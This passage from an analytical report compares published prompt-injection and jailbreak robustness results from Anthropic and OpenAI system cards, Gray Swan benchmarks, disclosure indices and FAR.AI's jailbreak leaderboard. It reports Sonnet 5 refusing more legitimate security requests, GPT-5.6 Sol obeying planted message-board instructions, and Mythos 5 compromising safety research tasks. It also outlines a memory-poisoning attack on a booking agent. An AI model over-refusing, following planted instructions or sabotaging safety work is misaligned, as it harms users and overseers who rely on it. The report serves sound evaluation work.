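| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%; 7 of 40 | 2.25%; 4 of 14 | 0.93%; 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%; 8 of 40 | 0.82%; 4 of 14 | 29.7%; 71 of 129 |

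No model is the most robust on every surface. Mythos 5 is among the most robust in coding but nearly as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 in the browser. Sonnet 5 has the lowest attack success rates for coding and browsing, but on the desktop attackers succeeded about four times as often against it as against Opus 5. If a deployer averaged a model's rates across surfaces, the result would not reflect the risk to any of its agents.

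The same setting can also have opposite effects on different surfaces. Turning off thinking raised Opus 4.8's per-attempt attack success rate from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. Anthropic doesn't explain why, so it would be risky to assume that more reasoning makes an agent safer.

An average per-attempt success rate can hide a weakness in one scenario. On the desktop, Opus 5's 0.54% rate represents about 15 successful attacks in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. Attacks succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the other 13. If a deployer's agent does similar work to the weak scenario, the average greatly understates the risk.

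The attackers differ too. For coding and desktop tasks, Anthropic uses Shade, an attacking program from Gray Swan that improves by trial and error. Before the coding test of the new models, Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. The coding figures for Opus 4.8 match those VentureBeat reported in May, which suggests that Anthropic did not retrain Shade for Opus 5. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 might well succeed more often than 0.56%.

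Anthropic also calls the browser test adaptive, but it describes curated environments that already contain attacks. It is unclear how far the red-teamers could revise those attacks after seeing how Opus 5 responded. But the grading looks sound, because a program in each environment checks whether the harmful action took place. This avoids the errors of the grading model that Anthropic used for Opus 4.5.

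Anthropic argues that these tests are harsher than real life, because real attackers risk detection with every attempt and usually do not know the details of the system. This argument is reasonable for a private agent inside one company but weaker for a browser extension sold to the public, since an attacker can install a copy and practise on it unobserved.

Robustness on a single surface is hard to track from one card to the next. VentureBeat's earlier comparison covered Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In coding, attackers failed in all 200 attempts without safeguards. On the desktop with thinking on, they succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts. Within 200 attempts, they succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By May, Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 was less robust in coding than Opus 4.7, but the increase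 from zero may also reflect a harder test or a stronger attacker.

### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser environments. The result prompted headlines such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Suppose that the environments are a random sample of the scenarios a deployer cares about, and that attackers with ten attempts could break a share $p$ of all such scenarios. The chance that a sample of 129 contains no breach is $(1-p)^{129}$. At 95% confidence, the largest $p$ compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

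$$(1-p)^{129}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/129} \approx 0.023$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 2.3%, or one scenario in 44, though it may be much lower. For any reasonably large test with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives nearly the same upper limit.

Ten attempts in one environment share the same page, task and checker, so they give much less information than ten attempts in ten different environments. Calculating the limit from all 1,290 attempts would therefore make it too low, at 0.23%. Opus 5's second clean run, with thinking off, adds little for the same reason.

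The calculation also shows little difference between the models once auto mode is on. Opus 4.8 had one breach in 129, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%, so the test cannot establish that Opus 5 is safer in this configuration. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also had no breaches, although their per-attempt rates without safeguards were 0.93% and 29.7%. In this test, the safeguards prevented most of the breaches for the less robust models.

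The 2.3% limit assumes a random sample, which is doubtful. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always sees the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing, but it also chose the websites, tasks and attack writers. The limit does not cover an agent that reads supplier invoices in Hungarian, for example, because the sample was not drawn from such scenarios. It also does not cover an agent that a deployer builds on Anthropic's programming interface (API). VentureBeat warns that the model comes without the product safeguards when used through the API, so 11 breaches in 129 is a better starting estimate for such an agent than zero.

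### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, covers jailbreaks as well as prompt injections. In the static jailbreak test, OpenAI counted how often the model refused to give unsafe help on a fixed set of prompts it had assembled about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Astra refused much more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the gap exaggerates the progress because the prompts target OpenAI's earlier models. Results on the half of the prompts that came from the held-out attacker are more informative.

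The multi-turn test is harder. Its attackers, which OpenAI derived from internal red-teaming exercises, adapt their approach to the model's answers over a conversation. The model must withstand every attempt in the budget, so one that resisted 99% of independent attempts would survive 100 of them only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$). Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. OpenAI says these held-out attackers were "quite different" from those it had used in training, so this result is the best evidence in the card that Astra's resistance to jailbreaks generalises.

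Both jailbreak tests leave out production safeguards. Anthropic's headline statement about jailbreaks of Claude Opus 5.5, its September 2026 model, instead concerns a system with cyber safeguards, for which Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. OpenAI's results help a deployer judge the model it would build on, while Anthropic's statement is about the protected product, so one can't replace the other.

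OpenAI tests resistance to prompt injection with automated evaluations built on GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, a score OpenAI calls saturated, meaning the test has almost no room left to show improvement. On indirect attacks, the resistance rate per query rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra.

The most worrying injection result for GPT-5.6 Sol is in the card's alignment section, where OpenAI describes a test of unwanted communication between agents. An agent has a browsing task but no internet connection, and it can reach a simulated message board. OpenAI has filled the board with instructions to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access, which amount to indirect prompt injections. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed none.

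OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to bring out the behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of everyday risk. Yet the same model, Sol, resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. A deployer who read only the robustness section would have missed how badly Sol could do against a different kind of planted text.

### When developers retire a test

OpenAI dropped two older injection tests from the Astra card, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them. GPT-5.5 had slipped from 0.998 to 0.963 on the connectors test. Later models presumably recovered, since OpenAI calls the test saturated, but the card has no connector score for Astra to confirm this. GPT-5.5's 0.963 is also unrelated to Sol's 96.23%, which comes from GPT-Red's attacks, so the two similar numbers don't show a flat trend.

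Anthropic has also retired some measures. VentureBeat reported that the company dropped its direct injection metric with Opus 4.6, arguing that indirect attacks matter more to businesses. With Sonnet 5, it stopped using Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark because, it says, its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. In the results Anthropic published on that benchmark in November 2025, attackers still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 63.0% of cases within a hundred attempts, so a demanding test can stop being useful within months.

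Developers have good reasons for these decisions. A test that every new model passes cannot help anyone choose between them, and attackers abandon methods that stop working. But a saturated test can still show that a new model is less robust than earlier ones. Publishing each new model's scores on the old tests, in one line per release, would take developers very little effort and would let deployers check for such declines.

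### Gray Swan's benchmark in two system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, usually called IPI, which is the closest thing to a shared measure in their two cards. The benchmark grew out of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. Dziemian's co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

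For the version in the Opus 5 card, participants attacked frontier models in 28 new scenarios covering coding, desktop and tool use. They tried to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or spend money. Anthropic says the selection removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between models. The results are attack success rates within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. Because the set of attacks is fixed, the results cannot show what the participants would have done with time to study a newer model.

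Astra looks much less robust on the benchmark than in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI reports that attacks on the benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, while in the internal tests Astra resisted GPT-Red on 99.79% of queries.

Some of that gap is a matter of units. Resistance of 99.79% is an attack success rate of 0.21%, and 15 independent attempts at that rate would give

$$1-0.9979^{15}\approx 3.1\%$$

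The remaining difference, from 3.1% to 8.5%, suggests that Gray Swan's attacks were harder for Astra to resist than GPT-Red's. The comparison with Sol also suggests this, since the attack success rate fell about eighteenfold from Sol to Astra on GPT-Red's attacks (3.77% to 0.21%) but only about threefold on Gray Swan's (27.0% to 8.5%). Measuring success within 15 attempts compresses large differences, but probably not by that much. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, which should have helped it resist the attacks. OpenAI's training clearly made Astra better at resisting outside attacks, but by much less than the internal score suggests.

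### One model with two scores

Both cards report how often attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts. Anthropic reported 20.0% in July, and OpenAI reported 27.0% in September. Both cards give the same name for the Gray Swan benchmark behind the figure.

Anthropic's 1,130 attacks came from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's 1,810 also included attacks from April, which may have been stronger. The systems tested may also have differed. Anthropic ran Sol through its public endpoint, with whatever safeguards that included, and OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. Nobody has published a breakdown, so a deployer cannot tell how much each difference contributed.

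Because of this, readers can't directly compare a number in one card with a number in the other. They can't conclude from Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% that Astra is about four times as vulnerable. Comparing Anthropic's 20.0% for Sol with OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra would also understate OpenAI's progress.

Comparisons within one card are more reliable. On Anthropic's set, attackers succeeded against Sol ten times as often as against Opus 5, and a single attempt on Sol (3.1%) worked more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, while its rivals' models may have had some, which would favour the rivals. The best rival model was Muse Spark, at 16.5%. Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because participants had targeted it when creating the attacks.

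Sol was tested on both sets, so its results allow a rough comparison between the cards. OpenAI's newer set was 1.35 times as hard for Sol as Anthropic's. It would have to be more than four times as hard for Opus 5 for that model to do as badly as Astra. That seems unlikely, so Opus 5 is probably more resistant than Astra to attacks like these. But a few April attacks that happened to work well on Claude models could overturn this inference. A test of all the models on one set would be much better evidence. Gray Swan has since launched a tracker of that kind, on which Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with an attack success rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

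Even within one card, an average over 28 scenarios can hide one where attacks often succeed, as the desktop results did. If each scenario counts equally, Opus 5's 2.0% could come from a 56% success rate in one scenario and zero in the rest. Applying the formula from the Opus 4.5 example to Sol's 3.1% per attempt gives about 38% within 15 attempts, almost twice the reported 20.0%. Differences between scenarios or overlap between attacks probably contributed to that gap too.

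### Differences within a model family

A good score for a developer's flagship doesn't necessarily apply to its other models. On Anthropic's set, the rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's measured rate was more than double Sol's, so Sol's result would mislead a deployer building on Luna.

The same problem has come up with the GPT-6 models. OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on 22 September 2026, and on 7 October it published an update with separate sections on jailbreaks and injections (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol matched Astra's 99.99% on direct attacks but resisted only 97.13% of indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same test for all three models, about 14 times as many indirect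 attacks succeed against GPT-6 Sol as against Astra, and GPT-6 Sol is only slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted 96.23%.

### The spring comparison brought up to date

By September 2026, OpenAI had filled some of the gaps VentureBeat found in the spring. It now reports an outside benchmark and shows how results change with the number of attempts, though its Gray Swan figure is an average across coding, desktop and tool use. The rows for Google and Meta still describe the models VentureBeat covered.

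| Developer and model | Surfaces with injection results | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards | Outside testing of injection | Regressions admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Tool use, coding, desktop, browser | Gray Swan's fixed set, Shade, professional red-teamers | Up to 15, 200 and 10 respectively | Off for Gray Swan's set; off and on elsewhere | Gray Swan's benchmark and attacking program; no live bounty results at launch | Less robust than Sonnet 5 in coding and the browser |
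| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Coding, desktop and tool use, combined | GPT-Red, Gray Swan's fixed set | Per query for GPT-Red; up to 15 for Gray Swan | On for Gray Swan's set; not stated for GPT-Red | Gray Swan | None for injection |
| Google, Gemini 3, spring 2026 | None | None published | None published | None published | None published for injection | No figures |
| Meta, Llama models and guardrails, spring 2026 | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo's public tests | Single score | Off and on | None found | Not applicable |

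The missing bounty matters because it is the part of Anthropic's testing in which outsiders attack the latest model directly. Opus 4.8 went through a one-week bounty. When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic was still setting one up and promised to add the results to the card. Until it does, the injection results for Opus 5 come from a fixed test set, an attack program refined against older models, and attacks that Anthropic curated.

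Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, is dated 1 September 2026. In it, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but says it responds badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the new model's card, but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models in the agent tests. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A model can therefore become better at ignoring instructions planted by third parties while becoming more willing to help a user do harm.

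There may be a trade-off in the other direction too. Sonnet 5 had the lowest browser rate of the four models in the July table, but Anthropic acknowledged in the Sonnet 5 card that the model refuses more legitimate cybersecurity requests than Sonnet 4.6. In a coding test reported in the Opus 5 card, Sonnet 5 helped with 91.55% of permitted security requests, compared with 99.82% for Opus 5. The low browser rate and the refusals may be unrelated, but a security firm considering Sonnet 5 for its browser result would want to check both.

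Launch announcements leave out most of this detail. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, while the card's wording is "similarly or better". The post also names Frontier Design and METR as outside evaluators but does not say that either tested prompt injection.

Opus 5.5 also changes which published figures apply to a deployment. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) explains that thinking can no longer be turned off, so deployers should compare the model with its predecessors' thinking-on results. The model's safeguards also reroute most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8. For those tasks, a deployer of Opus 5.5 relies on the older model's resistance to attack. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts in the browser without safeguards.

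## Studies that count and grade what developers disclose

Several research groups check many developers' disclosures against the same list of questions and publish a score for each developer. This saves deployers some of the reading needed to find out what each developer has published about robustness, which for ten developers would mean many hundreds of pages of system cards. The scores help identify developers that publish very little, but they are weak evidence of how well any model resists attack.

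### How these studies work

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build other products. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, set out their method in five steps:

1. They choose indicators, which are questions such as whether the developer runs a public bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws.
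2. They choose companies. In 2025 they contacted 23 and scored 13.
3. They gather information, mainly by asking each company for a report on its own practices. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, they searched public documents themselves. An AI agent helped, and they checked by hand everything it found.
4. They score each company, with one point for each of 100 indicators that it satisfies.
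5. They contact the companies, which can clarify their practices or publish more.

A company can therefore raise its score by taking part. In the 2024 edition, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher.

Graders check whether a company has published something, but they usually can't check whether it is true. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) admits that its staff cannot verify individual company claims and have to assume that official reports are truthful.

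A good disclosure score doesn't mean that a model is robust, either. Suppose one developer reports that attackers beat its model in 40% of scenarios and publishes the test code, while another publishes nothing about a model that attackers beat in only 2%. The first developer would get the points, even though its model is less robust. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly notes that the Future of Life Institute's grades do not certify how safely a model performs in production.

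### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Wan and colleagues describe this as a reversal of earlier progress, but they had also rewritten the indicators and changed the set of companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, explains that some of the new indicators set a higher bar, so the same disclosure could earn fewer points than before.

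Roughly half of the apparent 17-point fall in the average score disappears when the four companies scored for the first time are excluded. Those companies, DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14), average 21.5. The overall average of 40.69 across 13 companies implies a total of 529 points, and subtracting the newcomers' 86 leaves 443 for the nine returning companies, or about 49 each. Even that 49 is not directly comparable with the 2024 average of 58, because five companies from the 2024 edition had dropped out.

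Part of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the returning companies, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

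Most of the 100 indicators cover topics unrelated to robustness, such as training data, water use and the developer's largest customers. The table lists the eleven most relevant ones.

| Subject | What earns a point (one point each) |
|---|---|
| Risk evaluation | Evaluating risks before release and publishing the results at release; publishing the code and prompts needed to repeat the evaluation |
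| External testing | Naming the outside bodies that evaluated the model before release; naming the parties contracted to evaluate its risks |
| Mitigations | Listing the mitigations applied after initial training; matching them to risks; measuring and publishing their effect; publishing the code and prompts needed to repeat the measurement |
| Adversarial attacks | Disclosing protections in the developer's own products; providing or recommending protections for outside developers |
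| Bug bounty | Running a public bounty or reward programme that covers the model |

Only the two indicators on adversarial attacks mention such attacks in their definitions. No indicator covers who wrote the attacks used in training, what behaviour earned a reward or which attacks the developer held out. A developer could presumably earn the point for listing mitigations by naming adversarial training in a single sentence, and OpenAI's much fuller account of GPT-Red would earn no more on that indicator.

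Total scores are a poor guide to performance on these eleven indicators. IBM's 95 is the highest total in the index's history. It missed five indicators, including one outside the eleven, the overlap between training data and capability tests, which no company disclosed adequately. IBM therefore earned at least seven of the eleven. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except two, for the bug bounty and for a policy on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic therefore did at least as well as OpenAI on the other ten indicators in the table.

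The 13 companies commonly published risk evaluations but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before release.

### Agents without system cards

The AI Agent Index covers products built on top of models. For its February 2026 update, described in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a team led by Leon Staufer examined 30 chat, browser and workflow agents. The team used public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. They chose agents that were publicly available and easy to use, from developers valued at more than $1 billion.

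Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no third-party testing data for 23. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The team found published security incidents or concerns for five agents and documented prompt injection vulnerabilities for two. The other 28 may also have such vulnerabilities, since they can go undocumented when developers don't test or publish.

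For browser agents, 64% of the safety-related fields were empty, compared with 63% for business agents and 43% for chat agents. These fields include sandboxing (running an agent in a closed environment), third-party testing, bug bounties and known incidents. Browser agents were the most autonomous, and they read web pages that anyone can write.

Outside China, almost all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish system cards. Staufer argues that a model's card is not enough, because behaviour that matters for safety also depends on an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies.

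Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on a model that did very well in its developer's injection tests. The agent can make payments and keeps notes between sessions. A hotel review contains a planted instruction to record a new account number for deposits. The agent saves the number and pays a deposit into that account a week later, when the review is no longer in its context. If the developer's tests started every scenario with an empty memory, they could not have detected this weakness. The company could also make its agent safer than the model alone, for example by requiring a person to approve each new payee, but the model's card would not reflect that.

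Because many agents share a few models, hundreds of agents may become easier to attack at once if a developer releases a less robust version of one model. Staufer also sees an advantage in this sharing, because evaluating and monitoring a few models can benefit many agents.

### Grading promises about testing

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, graded 12 safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). These frameworks are the developers' own rules on catastrophic risks. The team used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). They gave lower marks for vague wording, so "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

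Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted, for each criterion, the best provision in any of the 12 frameworks would have scored only 54%.

The companies scored especially poorly on red-teaming. All 12 scored 10% or less on the criterion for open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has yet listed. Amazon and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for finding them. All 12 also scored 10% or less on using red-teaming results to update their models of how harm could occur.

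Under the evaluation criteria, developers should set measurable thresholds in pairs, one for risk and one for the safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches the risk threshold. As a hypothetical example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can write working malware for a beginner until expert red-teamers have spent 200 hours trying and failing to get such help from the protected version. A deployer could later check the system card for that result. These thresholds belong to the risk analysis and evaluation group of criteria, where a company with the best provision on every criterion would have scored 39%, the lowest ceiling of the four groups.

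A developer with a low score here may still be doing the work. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in research from 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because it did not appear in the framework and might have been a discontinued experiment. Developers may also fail to keep the commitments they disclose. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card.

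Two details affect how much weight the grades deserve. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%, though Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. They also assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its company ratings in July 2026, so a deployer should use those for current frameworks.

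### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, released the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

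Risk Assessment, the domain most relevant to robustness, has six indicators, including bug bounties, external testing before release and independent review of the developer's own evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead because of its broader set of evaluations and varied external testers. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai all failed.

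The reviewers found that almost no company obtained genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay external testers, which limits the testers' independence. OpenAI also said that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. These findings are useful to deployers because a system card that lists outside testers may give the impression of an independent audit.

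The Current Harms domain gives limited information about adversarial robustness. According to the institute, it covers how well safeguards withstand adversarial attacks, but most of its evidence on model behaviour comes from public safety benchmarks. None of the 37 indicators is specifically about prompt injection. The domain also includes two indicators new in this edition, military use and publicly reported incidents, so a company's grade could fall because of a defence contract even if its models became harder to attack.

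The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much a bug bounty contributed to a C+. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's GPT-Red paper or the system cards for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### A close reading of one system card

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, studied a single document in depth. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a 2026 review by the institute's Centre for AI Security and Safety. The reviewers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

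They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or proprietary methods, while others required very large amounts of computing power or model settings that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public API. Such results may still be correct, but a deployer has to take the developer's word for them. Simula found the same practices across the industry. It judged that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google on comparisons with other models and on contamination (test questions getting into the training data).

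The reviewers also examined how Anthropic presented bad news, which a count of disclosures would not measure. The card included a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. According to Simula, the card also showed weaker resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic disclosed these regressions, but beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, consistent with VentureBeat's earlier observation about the connectors score.

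Simula's summary does not name the older model or the surface on which injection resistance had fallen. In figures Anthropic published in July, Mythos 5 without safeguards was more robust than Opus 4.8 in coding, on the desktop and, narrowly, in the browser, so Simula's finding probably concerns a different earlier model or a different test. A deployer would need the full review and the original card to know whether the regression affects its own use.

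### Why the rankings differ

The table compares the three studies that score companies. Google's framework grade and AI Safety Index grades are for Google DeepMind, and Alibaba's index grades are for Alibaba Cloud.

| Company | Transparency Index, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, SaferAI's 2025 study | AI Safety Index, July 2026: overall | AI Safety Index, July 2026: Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
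| IBM | 95 | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| Anthropic | Middle group, average 36 | 34% | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | Middle group, average 36 | 33% | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google | Middle group, average 36 | 20% | C (2.01) | C+ |
| Meta | Middle group, average 36 | 21% | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | No framework | F (0.47) | F |
| Alibaba | 26 | No framework | D- (0.87) | F |
| Mistral | Bottom group, average 15 | No framework | F (0.33) | F |
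| xAI | 14 | 16% | F (0.65) | D- |

IBM is missing from two of the studies because of how they selected companies. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly for having the most capable models, and Stelling and colleagues chose those that had published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. A deployer can infer from IBM's score of 95 that it documents its models thoroughly, but can't infer how it would have done in the other two studies.

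Meta scores one percentage point above Google in the framework study but well below it in the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios and monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. The Future of Life Institute's index also counts what companies do, such as testing and safety research, and Google can show more of this work. But that can't fully explain the difference, because the institute also graded Google higher on frameworks alone, with a C to Meta's C-. For those grades, it used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but its own reviewers. Differences in judgement between graders, or changes to the frameworks between the two studies, could easily reverse a one-point lead.

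DeepSeek scores more than twice as high as xAI for transparency but slightly lower in the AI Safety Index. The transparency researchers award a point for openly releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as DeepSeek does. The AI Safety Index gives more credit for a safety framework, which DeepSeek lacks. DeepSeek does better than xAI in the index's Current Harms category, with a D- against an F. Reviewers of xAI cited reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of minors.

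Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index and told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral develops open models, which users can download and modify. But it was also among the three lowest scorers in a transparency study where developers of open models did better on average than the rest.

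Studies can grade the same practice differently. Anthropic got no point for a bug bounty in the Transparency Index, yet the Future of Life Institute credits all three of its leading companies, including Anthropic, with bounty programmes. The Transparency Index counts only public programmes that cover the particular model. The studies are also seven months apart, and Anthropic has since put Claude Opus 4.8 through a one-week bounty on prompt injection.

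## Independent tests and incidents compared with developers' claims

Anyone with an API account can attack a commercial model and count how often the attacks succeed, so outsiders can check some of what developers report without seeing the training data or internal tests. By October 2026, several groups had tested recent Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models this way. Their results mostly support OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims that their models resist known attacks well, but they also reveal weaknesses that the developers' headline figures don't show.

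### A price for breaking each model

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, tested the flagship models of four developers in June and July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, which FAR.AI calls variants. The team drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more.

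The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. This definition captures methods that an attacker could reuse and excludes lucky successes. A model can therefore help with a fair number of individual requests and still have a count of zero universal jailbreaks.

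| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided variants | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The dollar figures estimate what an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by random search. About one random variant in 16 worked against Grok 4.5 and one in 56 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI converts such rates into costs, correcting for variants that largely duplicate one another. An attacker without the toolkit would face different costs, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular attacker would spend. Costs also depend heavily on expertise. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the red-teamer's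 variants worked about 26 times as often as the random ones.

For the two models in which testing found no universal jailbreaks, the cost is a statistical lower limit. Zero successes in 1,000 random variants is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The result shows that working attacks are rare, but a pool of 100 million variants could still contain up to about 300,000 of them.

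FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one finding. It claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every domain. The technical report requires success in only one domain, and the expert-guided search found no universal jailbreak in biology for that model.

Even the biology result is less reassuring than it looks, because FAR.AI counted an answer as harmful only if three automated graders all flagged it, and they missed many real jailbreaks. When FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the safe answers but had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% in biology. The misses can't have been spread evenly across all answers, since the same graders confirmed ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. With an even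 spread, an attack that worked every time would have scored about 67%, too low to qualify as universal. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed 11.4% of real jailbreaks.

FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which it calls dynamic. These attacks require a new search against the live model, which would have been too expensive for so many variants and requests. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore a large static test of jailbreaks in chat, without tools or planted instructions.

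The Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published with the leaderboard, requires only that a model withstand readily available static attacks, using defences that other developers already use and describe publicly, such as input and output filters and monitors that check the model's reasoning. Failing the standard is strong evidence that the developer neglected this engineering, but passing is only weak evidence of security because the standard excludes many kinds of attack.

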